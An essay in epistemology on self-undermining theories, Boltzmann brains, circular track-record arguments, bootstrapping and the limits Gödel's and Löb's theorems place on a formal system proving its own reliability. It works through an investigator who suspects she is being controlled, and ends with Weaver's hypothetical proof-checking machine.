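Carroll admits that a cognitively unstable theory might be true. He also doubts that any evidence could count against it, since a random brain might contain the same evidence. He proposes that scientists give such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. The philosopher David Chalmers has briefly suggested something similar. With a prior of zero, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of zero whatever the evidence, so no evidence can raise the probability of a theory that would then discredit that evidence.

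In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani reports an objection from the philosopher Matt Kotzen. Suppose someone manipulates all of a person's evidence, including her evidence about the manipulation. She could never have good evidence that he exists, yet his existence might explain what she sees well enough to deserve more than a negligible probability. This objection seems decisive in the investigator's case, because people do sometimes drug and mislead one another, and their victims' inability to prove it doesn't make it less common.

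*Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) raises another difficulty. Carroll's reason for ruling out universes full of Boltzmann brains seems to apply to universes full of any badly misled minds, such as simulated ones. Suppose engineers plan a machine that will create vast numbers of misled simulated minds if and only if a nuclear war begins. Anyone who is sure in advance that such minds will never exist must expect either that every attempt to build the machine will mysteriously fail or that there will never be a nuclear war. Building the machine would then seem to be an excellent way to prevent nuclear war.

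### The Labelscramble case

In a later paper, *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. In his main example, the investigator has a headache and swallows a pill from a bottle that she believes contains aspirin. Then she looks at the label and sees the word "Labelscramble" and a warning that the drug makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles.

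If she has not taken Labelscramble, her eyes are fine, so she should believe the label and conclude that she has taken it. If she has taken it, the words she saw were random, so they seem to give her no reason to think she has.

Elga leaves the probabilities open, so suppose she already knew that the drug existed. Before reading the label, she gave a 0.1 percent chance to having taken it, and a 0.2 percent chance to the pharmacy having put labels on its bottles at random. Otherwise, the bottle held properly labelled aspirin. A random or hallucinated label could carry any of 1,000 drug descriptions, all equally likely, and she would never misread a real aspirin label as this one. For each explanation, the chance that it is true and that she sees these words is:

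- Labelscramble: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Random labelling: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002
- Properly labelled aspirin: 0.997 × 0 = 0

Dividing by the total, 0.000003, gives a one in three chance that she took Labelscramble and a two in three chance that the pharmacy labelled the bottle at random.

Her confidence stays at one in three, even though she now has a serious reason to distrust her eyes. The calculation used only the fact that she seemed to see those words and how often she would seem to see them under each explanation, including the one in which she hallucinates, so it didn't depend on what she saw being accurate. Repeating the calculation because she now distrusts her eyes would count the same evidence twice.

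The answer depends on what else she thought might have gone wrong. In each row below, she started with a 0.1 percent chance of having taken the drug.

| Faults she allowed for beforehand | Confidence that she took Labelscramble |
|---|---|
| Labelscramble only | 100% |
| Labelscramble, and random labelling at twice the probability | 33% |
| Labelscramble and 19 other faults, all equally likely | 5% |
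| The same 20 faults, but Labelscramble produces 100 random characters | Almost zero |

The first row matches Elga's first version of the case. The investigator should be certain both that she hallucinated the words and that they are true. She can be certain of both because random processes sometimes produce true sentences, and she knew beforehand that she would see this one only if it was true. Her reason for believing it does not depend on her ability to read labels.

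In the third row, she should be certain that something is wrong without having much idea what. Elga calls the possible faults "fishy" hypotheses. He thinks the loop is tempting partly because people see that the evidence makes no particular fault likely, and conclude that it does not make it likely that something is wrong. Even if she had only a one in a million chance of misreading a real aspirin label this way, she should be about 95 percent confident that something was wrong.

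The last row shows that evidence can also count against the fault it seems to reveal. If the drug makes people see random strings of letters and spaces, they would see this text about once in 10¹⁴³ times. In that case, a sensible label is excellent evidence that she did not take Labelscramble, although something else has gone wrong.

Labelscramble does not affect memory, so extending the argument to memory takes a further step. Elga's 2024 draft adapts an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which travellers reach Shangri-La by route A or route B. On arrival, those who took route A have their memory of it replaced with a false memory of route B. A coin toss sends one traveller by route B, and she is certain of her route during the journey. Once she arrives, she should be only 50 percent confident that she took route B, because she would remember it either way. Bayes' rule in its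 usual form cannot produce this drop, since it never lowers a confidence of 100 percent.

Elga's remedy is to *bracket* the memory. The traveller should treat as evidence only the fact that she seems to remember route B, and judge that fact as she would have beforehand. The investigator can do the same with her memory of an interview. But she can't bracket all her reasoning, so Elga's drug cases are much more useful to someone whose information or memory is suspect than to someone who may no longer be able to do the calculation.

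### What the cosmological evidence supports

The case of Boltzmann brains depends partly on a disputed principle called *Center Indifference*. Suppose a person thinks the universe contains several observers and that, as far as her evidence goes, she could be any of them. The principle requires her to assign the same probability to being each one.

Someone who believes that there are countless Boltzmann brains should think that she is almost certainly one if the principle is true, but can remain confident that she is not if it is false. Elga then compares the possibility of being a Boltzmann brain in such a universe with that of being an ordinary human in a universe too small to contain any Boltzmann brains.

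The physicist Don Page's *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) explains why the evidence may favour the hypothesis that we are ordinary humans rather than Boltzmann brains. A brain formed by chance could have any experience, and most possible experiences are a jumble. Suppose there are a million jumbled experiences for every orderly one. A theory on which nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains then makes any particular orderly experience about a million times less probable than a theory on which all observers are ordinary. The first theory would need a prior about a million times higher for the two to be equally probable given that experience. Page concludes that cosmologists do not need a special rule against unstable theories.

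Carroll had rejected a similar calculation because it treats a person as a random draw from all observers. He illustrates the problem with an example from two other physicists. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. By the same reasoning, the fact that we are human would lower that chance to less than 1 percent before anyone had looked. Carroll would compare a person only with observers who share her exact experiences, but nearly all of those would still be Boltzmann brains.

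There is no agreed way to settle this, and Elga acknowledges that his own model adopts Page's position. Maggiani points out that some rival rules strongly favour theories with more observers. Under those rules, a medieval peasant looking at a cloud would already have had overwhelming evidence for Boltzmann brains.

Elga also considers cosmological evidence so strong that a human in a small universe would hardly ever come across it. Someone who found such evidence would have to take seriously other fishy hypotheses besides the one that she is a Boltzmann brain. She might be a brain in a vat or having a mental breakdown, or everyone she has met might be an actor in a conspiracy. As in the third row of the table, she should conclude that something is badly wrong without settling on an explanation. She should believe that she is a Boltzmann brain only if that explained her evidence far better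 than every rival hypothesis. Elga finds it implausible that it would, but says that if it did, she would have a good reason for her belief.

Maggiani suggests a more mundane explanation, that the leading model of cosmology works well over the periods scientists can study but not over 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years. Physicists already treat particle theories this way, trusting them at the distances they can test but not at much shorter ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem doesn't come from particular cosmologies. It says that people with no prior preference among hypotheses would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even if none existed, but that with the right kind of prior, they could know that the universe was full of Boltzmann brains and still believe that they themselves were ordinary.

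### Keeping the science and rejecting the conclusion

One can also accept the prediction of countless Boltzmann brains but deny that it gives anyone reason to think she is one. In *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, Dogramaci (2019) appeals to the rule that people should use all their evidence. Most minds with a person's experiences may be Boltzmann brains, but the evidence for this also includes a great deal of evidence that she lives on Earth in an ordinary body.

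Dogramaci has to explain why the same reply fails in a drug trial. Suppose 90 percent of the people in a trial get a drug that makes them hallucinate an apple, and the rest get a placebo. A participant who sees an apple should conclude that she is probably hallucinating, even if the apple is real. She cannot cite the apple as proof that she got the placebo. Dogramaci argues that her knowledge of the trial does not depend on the apple, whereas any reason to think she was a Boltzmann brain would depend entirely on ordinary science, so she could not reject the science and keep that conclusion. He accepts that Boltzmann brains with the same evidence should reason the same way, and would be rational but wrong.

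Elga agrees that it would be unreasonable for her to conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain, but he adds that she may still not be entitled to keep trusting the science and might have to conclude that something is wrong somewhere. This is a serious problem for using Dogramaci's reply against a controller. The investigator could argue that she cannot use the memo to discredit her files because it came from them, but a controlled investigator could argue the same.

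*Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2024) offers a simpler reply. Suppose a person starts with odds of 1 to 100 that she is a Boltzmann brain. Her evidence would have to be 100 times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer to make the two possibilities equally likely. It is actually less probable for a Boltzmann brain, which, unlike an ordinary observer, could have any jumble of experiences. Her evidence can therefore support a universe full of Boltzmann brains without making it any more likely that she is one.

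This requires them to reject Center Indifference, which they argue has an absurd consequence. They say it implies that, even if we assume a person is an ordinary, reliable observer, no evidence could make it more than 50 percent likely that the vast majority of brains with her evidence are Boltzmann brains. Pittard replies in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that they wrongly treat this claim about brains with her evidence as improbable from the start.

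Pittard imagines someone who remembers tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. A reliable observer would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of getting that result. A random memory of the total would be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. So even if only a tenth of the minds with orderly experiences were Boltzmann brains, nearly all the minds with this memory would be. Pittard seems right about this, which answers their objection to the principle but does not show that the principle is true.

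### Doubt without Boltzmann brains

Pittard also argues that this debate has focused on the wrong danger. He agrees that nobody should conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. But suppose the apparent evidence for a universe full of them became as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies. There would be three possibilities:

1. The universe will contain a vast majority of Boltzmann brains among minds like hers.
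2. Scientists really do agree that their best models predict this, but the prediction is wrong.
3. The prediction is wrong and scientists do not agree on it, and her impression that they do comes from a dream, a simulation or some other deception.

By Center Indifference, she cannot believe the first possibility and keep trusting her senses and memory. The third also undermines that trust, because anything that could invent a scientific consensus could have invented much else. Only the second lets her keep her general trust in her mind, and it becomes harder to believe as the apparent evidence gets stronger. She might therefore have to give up that trust without ever thinking it likely that she was a Boltzmann brain.

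Deceptions on this scale can't be dismissed just because they are improbable, since an improbable hypothesis can still be the best explanation of something even less probable. Pittard illustrates this with another case involving coins. A man collects 100 coins during the day from shops, sofas and fountains, walks into the woods alone, tosses each one once, and sees every one land tails. The chance that 100 fair coins would all land the same way is one in 2⁹⁹. Dreams and hallucinations are also unlikely, but far more likely than that, so he should probably suspect that he is having one.

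Pittard concedes that the present evidence for Boltzmann brains is much too weak to have this effect. His argument also depends on Center Indifference, but the investigator's problem does not, because she has no duplicates to confuse herself with. She can use the lesson about the coins even if she rejects that principle. Pittard also notes that many deceptions would corrupt a person's senses or memory but leave her reasoning sound, so she could consistently conclude that she was being deceived. The arguments from Wright and Rinard become a threat only when the doubt extends to reasoning itself.

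### What to make of the memo

The investigator should compare how likely she was to find the memo under each explanation. Suppose, before opening the folder, she thought there was a 5 percent chance that someone was controlling her, and a 2 percent chance that nobody was but someone was forging papers in the files. A controller would usually hide such a memo, while a forger might well plant one to discredit her. If there was neither a controller nor a forger, she might still find an old joke or training exercise and misunderstand it.

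| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of finding the memo | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is controlling her | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| Someone is only forging papers | 2% | 30% | 68% |
| Neither | 93% | 0.2% | 21% |

On these figures, the memo should raise her confidence that someone is controlling her from 5 to 11 percent, and that someone is interfering in one way or the other from 7 to 79 percent. She should therefore neither believe the memo nor dismiss it. If a controller would carelessly leave her such a memo 20 percent of the time, the chance of control would rise to 56 percent. If he would never let her see one, finding it would rule out control, just as a sensible label ruled out the drug that produces gibberish.

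Even if the memo is fake, it weakens her case against the treasurer, because whoever forged it may have forged the ledger too. Suppose he is 98 percent likely to be guilty if nobody has interfered, 70 percent if there is a forger, and about 33 percent if someone has controlled her. Finding the memo lowers her confidence in his guilt from 94 percent to about 72 percent, mostly because there may be a forger.

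To estimate these chances, she needs some knowledge from outside the suspect files of how controllers and forgers behave, much as she needed to know about Labelscramble before she read the label. She should also have her colleague read the memo and check the arithmetic.

Further evidence could still justify her in believing that someone controlled her. Suppose the memo came in a sealed envelope that a solicitor had held since the first week, and it correctly listed the steps she would take in the third month. If a real controller's plan would be that accurate half the time, a forger's memo one time in a hundred, and an innocent document one time in a thousand, the chance of control rises to about 89 percent. She would have reached that conclusion from evidence she found while probably under someone's control. Her confidence in the treasurer's guilt should then fall to about 37 percent.

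## Whether a mind can test or prove its own reliability

If the investigator was right about nearly all of the forty cases she has closed, that seems a good reason to trust her judgment about the treasurer. The strength of that reason depends on who decided she was right. If the thieves confessed, or the stolen money turned up in their accounts, her record is an ordinary test with an outside check. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, notes that most appeals to a track record outside philosophy are like this. But suppose nobody else ever looked into those cases, and she counts herself right in all forty because she reworked the old files and reached the same conclusions.

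An argument involves *epistemic circularity* when it tries to show that a source of belief is reliable using premises that depend on that same source. For example, a person might use her own judgment to assess whether her judgment is reliable. The American philosopher William Alston gave the term this meaning, and he thought such arguments were better than they look.

### The track-record argument

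Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, works mainly with sense perception. Someone who wants to show that her senses are reliable could collect a large and varied sample of the beliefs they have given her:

1. On Monday she formed the belief, by looking, that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was one.
2. On Tuesday she formed the belief, by looking, that there was a tree in front of her, and there was one.
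3. She goes on like this through the whole sample, and 97 percent of the beliefs turn out to be true.
4. So her senses are a reliable source of beliefs.

She has to rely on the senses to check the second half of each premise. To find out whether there really was a goldfinch, she has to look again, hear a neighbour's answer, or have someone look at a photograph from a camera she set up. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that people could use it to work out where a goldfinch must have been, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. People would still have to use their senses to develop the science and to gather the necessary facts about that particular garden.

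More indirect arguments have the same problem. People who rely on their senses can predict and control events, and they usually agree with one another about what is in front of them. This would be surprising if their senses were unreliable. But they look to find out whether a prediction came true, and they listen to find out whether others agree.

An argument is *logically* circular when its conclusion is one of its premises, as in "the treasurer did it, therefore the treasurer did it". The track-record argument isn't circular in this way, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not reliability. The circularity appears only when someone asks why she should accept those premises. If pressed long enough, she will have to answer that her senses can be trusted, and anyone who seriously doubted that would doubt the premises too.

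Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it. He thinks it plausible that the senses, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it absurd to try to prove by reasoning that our reasoning is sound. He compared it to settling doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man whether he is honest. The man would say yes whether or not he was honest, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains.

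### Alston's defence and the crystal ball

Alston agrees that the argument relies in practice on what it is supposed to establish, but denies that this makes it worthless. He says an argument can justify a conclusion only if a person is justified in believing its premises, the premises support the conclusion, and the argument can give the conclusion some justification it didn't already have. The circularity would prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion if a person had to be justified in trusting her senses *before* she could be justified in believing, for example, that she saw a goldfinch.

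He thinks she doesn't have to be. If it looks to her as though there is a goldfinch and she has no reason to think otherwise, she is justified in believing there is one. A child who has never wondered whether eyesight is reliable can be justified too. Both rely on their senses being reliable, but relying on something is different from being justified in believing it. So her premises can be justified while her belief that her senses are reliable is not, and the argument can then supply the missing justification.

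Alston rejects the stricter requirement because it has no natural stopping point. Suppose that, besides the experience of a goldfinch, she needs a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. We could then ask whether she also needs a justified belief that the experience and the first belief together are reliable. If we have to stop somewhere, he asks why we shouldn't stop at the beginning, with the experience alone.

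On this view, the investigator's forty out of forty could justify her in trusting her judgment, provided her judgment really is good. She may lose confidence in the argument once she notices that it is circular, but Alston says this would not change the justification it had already given her.

The proviso turns out to be a large one. In a later passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston admits that we could say the same of gazing into a crystal ball. A fortune-teller could check the ball's past predictions by asking the ball how they turned out. *If* the ball is reliable, her record justifies her in trusting it. But people who ask which sources are reliable want to separate the good ones from the bad ones, and this conditional is true of both. (He went on to offer a practical defence of our ordinary ways of forming beliefs.)

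This seems to take back what Alston had just granted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he was using two senses of "show". Someone can show that her senses are reliable by having a good argument with justified premises, even if nobody is convinced. Showing it *to* someone requires premises that he accepts, and a person who doubts her senses won't accept premises based on them. The distinction makes Alston consistent but doesn't help the investigator. Her forty old files may have justified her in trusting her judgment if nobody has tampered with it, but not if somebody has. She gets the same score either way and cannot tell which case she is in.

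She might try to find out by examining the argument itself. She would have to show that its premises are justified, which requires a general principle that conclusions she reaches by careful judgment are justified. Alston holds that such a principle can be true only if the source of the conclusions is reliable, so she would have to assume outright that her judgment is reliable, and the argument would become logically circular after all.

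Alston concludes that nobody can justify all her beliefs by argument at once. She can defend any one of them as thoroughly as she likes, but her argument will always rely on other beliefs that she hasn't yet justified. He thinks this should humble philosophers but doesn't threaten ordinary knowledge. That seems fair for someone with no particular reason to doubt herself.

Bondy thinks Alston conceded too much to circular arguments. Many unreliable sources, such as tea leaves, crystal balls and gut feelings, could each produce a perfect record if they were checked only against themselves. So if someone's only reason to trust a source is a record of this kind, they have a strong reason to suspect that the source is unreliable, and they aren't justified in trusting it. A defender of Alston could answer that the unreliability of tea leaves is no reason to doubt eyesight. This answer is more convincing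 for eyesight than for the investigator's judgment, since she has been told that her judgment may be unreliable.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes such arguments look much worse. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable, and she never checks the tank in any other way. She looks at the gauge each day and reasons as follows:

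1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

On other days it reads "half" or "empty", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she notes that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten and concludes that it is reliable.

She has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have given a broken one ten out of ten too. But a reliabilist seems forced to approve of every step. She is justified in believing the first line because her eyes are reliable, and the second because the gauge is reliable. The third follows from the other two, and ten successes in a row are decent evidence of reliability. Vogel called this procedure *bootstrapping* and concluded that reliabilism is false.

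Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, shows how hard it is to accept Roxanne's daily beliefs that the gauge was right but reject her final generalisation that it is reliable. If the gauge has five possible readings and gives them at random, the chance that it will be right ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So if Roxanne is entitled to believe that it was right on all ten days, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it works.

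Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes the generalisation. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. In a single day, she can read "full", believe that the tank is full, and deduce that the gauge is always right. The problem therefore seems to begin as soon as she believes the gauge.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem arises for any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can give a person knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Many evidentialists hold such a theory, since they think she can learn that a wall is red from the way it looks without first investigating how well looks indicate colour. If so, she could then deduce that it is not a white wall under a red light, and so rule out trick lighting without looking at the lamps. Cohen called this the problem of *easy knowledge*.

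Roxanne would still justify her beliefs too easily if beliefs became justified together, by forming a coherent whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Van Cleve's point that she could then go through the same steps and end up with her beliefs about the tank and her belief about the gauge justified at the same moment.

*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) describes a puzzle about using a method to certify itself. Doing so seems deeply wrong, but if the method is legitimate, it is hard to see why one shouldn't.

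### The problem of the criterion

The obvious remedy is to require Roxanne to know that the gauge is reliable *before* she can learn anything from it. This is sensible for gauges, because she can use a dipstick. Applied to every source, it leads to a problem that the Pyrrhonian skeptics raised in ancient Greece. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as two claims:

1. A person can know that a belief from some source is true only if she first knows that the source is reliable.
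2. She can know that the source is reliable only if she first knows that some beliefs from it are true.

She might check one source with another, such as her memory with her eyes. By the first claim, she must already know that her eyes are reliable, and by the second, she can't know this until she knows that some of what they have shown her is true. She needs a third source for that, and because people have only a few kinds of source, she soon comes back to one she has already used. This time the circle is logical, because she has to know a thing before she can know it, so if both claims are true, she knows nothing.

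Rejecting the first claim makes easy knowledge possible again. Van Cleve thinks we may have to accept it to avoid skepticism. McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, looks for a way to avoid endorsing Roxanne's reasoning while keeping the idea that some sources give justification directly. Others reject the second claim and say that we know some sources are reliable without inferring it from anything else, or that we are entitled to assume it.

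This means nobody can reasonably tell the investigator to prove her memory, eyesight and logic reliable before she uses any of them. But she still needs to know when a circular test is worthless, which depends on what is wrong with it.

### What is wrong with a circular test

One fault of a circular argument for one's own reliability is that it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) illustrates this with two women looking at a lake. Susan believes that there is a lake. Sally has the same experience, but whenever something appears to her, she believes that it isn't there and that she is in the Matrix, having an experience of it. Susan can produce an excellent track record by checking her beliefs against further experiences. Sally can do the same by looking again, concluding again that there is no lake, and counting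 her first belief as correct.

Susan notices this and loses confidence in her own way of forming beliefs. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame her. But on Alston's view, her track record still justifies her in trusting it, and since she has read Alston, she believes that too. So she withholds a belief that she thinks she is justified in holding, which Lynch and Silva regard as a kind of hypocrisy. They take this as a sign that Alston's view is more problematic than he thought.

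After the colleague's warning, the investigator doubts her own judgment, so her own argument cannot persuade her. But failure to persuade can't be the only problem with such arguments, because nobody in Vogel's story doubts the gauge.

A second diagnosis is that a circular argument can't remove a reason to doubt the source it relies on. If someone has reason to think a source is unreliable, she has a defeater for everything it tells her, including anything she might use to defend it. Michael Bergmann holds that circular arguments can justify their conclusions only when nobody doubts the source or ought to doubt it. This diagnosis fits the investigator best. The warning casts as much doubt on her verdicts on the old files as on her case on the treasurer, so she can't use those verdicts to answer it. If the colleague had said that someone began steering her four months ago, the warning wouldn't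 cast doubt on her conclusions from earlier years, provided she could rely on her memory of them and didn't reassess them.

Roxanne has no defeater either. She just doesn't know whether her gauge works. A subverted reasoner whom nobody has warned doesn't know to question their own reliability.

Titelbaum suggests that Roxanne's test is faulty because it could not have come out badly. He imagines a king who hears an unreliable rumour that his new jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo to spend the evening describing his conquests, telling true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The rumour happens to be true, and so is every story. It would still be absurd for the king to think that he now had good reason to believe the rumour.

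Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation*, and defines it by three conditions that hold before it starts:

- The person is not yet justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that she will not end up with justification for denying it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification would allow such an investigation. Vogel had considered a similar idea and rejected it, because a person who asks herself whether she is conscious can't get the answer no, yet she surely knows that she is conscious. Titelbaum replies that she was already justified in believing this before she asked, so her case doesn't meet the first condition.

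Rereading old files is not always a no-lose investigation, because an investigator might find that she had accused someone who was abroad. But she cannot learn from the files whether there is a controller who would make every check pass, as the earlier calculation about rechecking showed.

Titelbaum shows that a theory can rule out no-lose investigations if it holds that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. Suppose the king could tell, at the end of the evening, that he still had no justification for believing the rumour. He knows that he would have had some if the rumour were true, so he could infer that it was false. The evening could therefore have counted against the rumour. This defence is unlikely to help a subverted reasoner, because if a hypnotist has made a bad step in her reasoning feel right, she lacks justification for her conclusion and has no way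 to notice.

### Asking the source directly

Barnett thinks it is a mistake to look for a special fault in circular arguments. On his view, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she relies on a gauge she has no reason to trust and concludes that the tank is full. If she may not trust its readings about fuel, she may not use them to show that the gauge is reliable, and this fully explains why her argument fails. In effect, he extends White's calibration rule from a person's own conclusions to gauges and witnesses, for cases where the person has no other reason to favour one answer over the other.

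He tests this on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", and he says yes. Her question is the one Reid put to the man of doubtful honesty. The table shows what she should conclude if the possibilities she allowed for were equally likely.

| What the islander might be | Chance that he is a knight, before and after he says yes | Chance that his answer to an unrelated question is right, before and after |
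|---|---|---|
| Knight or fool | 50% → 67% | 75% → 83% |
| Knight or knave | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Knight, fool or knave | 33% → 40% | 50% → 50% |

In the first row, the answer is some evidence that the islander is a knight, because a fool would have said no half the time. It is weaker evidence than his word about somebody else. If he says that another islander is a knight, the visitor should be 75 percent confident that this is true, compared with 67 percent when he says it of himself. The difference arises because a fool who is wrong about himself always errs in the same direction, by claiming to be a knight.

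Descartes used his reason to show that his reason was trustworthy. Keith DeRose defended him by arguing that reason might have examined itself and found itself wanting, so the fact that it did not is some evidence in its favor. Barnett replies that this helps only against fools. Descartes feared a demon that had made his reason go wrong systematically, which would make it like a knave, who always says that he is a knight. In the last row, the visitor becomes more confident that the islander is a knight, but also more confident, to exactly the same degree, that he is a knave.

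A controller who wanted the investigator to be wrong would make her unreliable judgment seem reliable to her, just as a knave claims to be honest. Self-examination is more useful when a source has many chances to reveal that it is unreliable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that while it is foolish to check a crystal ball against itself and dogmatic to take a witness's word for his own honesty, one can reasonably use a rich body of his testimony to judge how reliable he is. A witness who talks for six hours may contradict himself. Even Roxanne could learn something from her gauge, Bondy notes, since a working gauge should fall as she drives and rise when she buys fuel. But a careful controller, like a careful liar, would avoid such inconsistencies.

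Barnett does not think his argument leads to general skepticism, because he suspects that our own faculties differ from gauges and witnesses. A person may be justified in relying on her reasoning without prior evidence that it is reliable, and if so, she may also use it to examine itself. This would let someone with no evidence about her reasoning rely on it, but it is much less clear that the investigator, who has evidence against hers, can do the same. If a controller has put a conclusion into her head, it also isn't obvious whether it counts as the work of her own faculties or as a stranger's testimony.

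### What a system can prove about itself

A proof of one's own reliability might seem to offer more than a track record, since it doesn't depend on a sample of past successes. Mathematicians know the exact limits of such proofs for *formal systems*, which consist of precisely stated axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them.

The results below require that a computer following a fixed procedure can list the axioms of the system, called S, and that S can do basic arithmetic. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic matters because one can give every sentence and proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. S can then express claims about what S can prove.

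Prov(A) stands for the claim that S has a proof of A, expressed in arithmetic in the standard way. A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including 0 = 1, so "S is consistent" can be written as "not Prov(0 = 1)".

Kurt Gödel published his *second incompleteness theorem* in 1931. In words, a consistent system that meets the two conditions cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols:

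If S is consistent, then S does not prove: not Prov(0 = 1)

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. A system might be expected to prove, for any statement A, that if it has a proof of A, then A is true. *Löb's theorem* is that it can do this only for statements it can prove anyway:

If S proves: Prov(A) → A, then S proves: A

The proof uses a strange sentence. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that S can prove equivalent to "Prov(L) → A", or "if S can prove this very sentence, then A". The argument then goes as follows:

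1. Suppose S proves Prov(A) → A.
2. If S has a proof of L, it also has a proof of Prov(L) → A, because the two are equivalent. It has a proof of Prov(L) too, since it can verify any proof it has. Putting these together gives a proof of A. S can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
3. From steps 1 and 2, S proves Prov(L) → A.
4. That is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
5. S can verify that proof, so it proves Prov(L). By step 3, it proves A.

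Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1" means that S is consistent. If S could prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem S could prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

### Weaver's machine

Weaver illustrates this with a hypothetical intelligent machine that reasons within S and may perform some action only after it has established a statement A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that also reasons within S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

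The machine can't act on the assistant's report that A has a proof in S. The machine then knows Prov(A), but it needs A. To infer A from Prov(A), it would have to prove Prov(A) → A, and by Löb's theorem it can do that only if it can already prove A. It has to ask for the assistant's proof and check it line by line, although it knows the check will succeed. The same limit applies to its own reasoning. Even if it had a short demonstration that a proof of A exists but is too long for any computer to write out, it still couldn't conclude A.

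One could simply program the machine to accept Prov(A) as permission whenever it would accept A. This deals with the assistant, but Weaver describes a related problem that it doesn't solve. Suppose the machine needs to know that every whole number has some property. It may be able to prove that, for each number, S has a proof that the number has the property, and still be unable to prove that all numbers have it. (The AI researchers Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had raised several of these difficulties.)

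Weaver gets around this by adding a symbol, □, to the language. □A means that A is *assertible*, or has a perfect rational justification. The machine can always infer □A from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from □A. Weaver also adds an axiom that all the main axioms of the enlarged system are assertible. Since its deductions lead only from assertible statements to assertible statements, the system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that the statement of its own consistency is assertible too.

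Gödel's theorem still holds, because the system proves only that its consistency is assertible, which is weaker than proving that it is consistent. A separate *box rule* lets the machine take any action given □A ("A is assertible") that it could take given A. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine infers □A and acts on it.

One drawback is that the machine cannot infer that a statement is true from its being assertible, so it acts on statements it has not strictly established. Another is that it has to give up some ordinary logic, since it may not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. If it kept that assumption, or had a general rule for removing the □, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" would cause problems. With the rule, for example, the machine could prove both that sentence and its negation.

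The third drawback matters most to someone who suspects a controller. Weaver can guarantee that the machine will not prove false arithmetic statements assertible only if the original axioms are true, and consistent axioms can be false. His example adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, this causes no contradiction. But a machine that starts from these axioms can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, it can then prove that every statement is assertible, and the box rule permits any action that some statement would permit. A controller who slipped in the false axiom would therefore have a machine that proved all its own theorems assertible but was permitted to take any of these actions.

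### What a self-proof would be worth

Suppose the investigator could write out all her reasoning as a formal system and found in it a proof that the system was consistent. If the system met the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the proof would show that her reasoning was inconsistent, because a consistent system of that kind cannot prove its own consistency, while an inconsistent one can prove anything. This makes the proof worse evidence of reliability than the word of Reid's man, who would say he was honest whether he was or not.

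Some systems too weak to do ordinary arithmetic can prove their own consistency. Mathematicians can also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using stronger assumptions, such as those of set theory, but these would hardly reassure someone who doubted Peano arithmetic. Consistency would not be enough for the investigator anyway, because a carefully planted case against the treasurer, with a forged ledger and a matching false memory, might contain no contradiction.

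Every consistent system that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem cannot prove its own consistency, even if all its theorems are true. The lack of such a proof is therefore no sign that anything is wrong, and these theorems give no reason to conclude that minds are unreliable.

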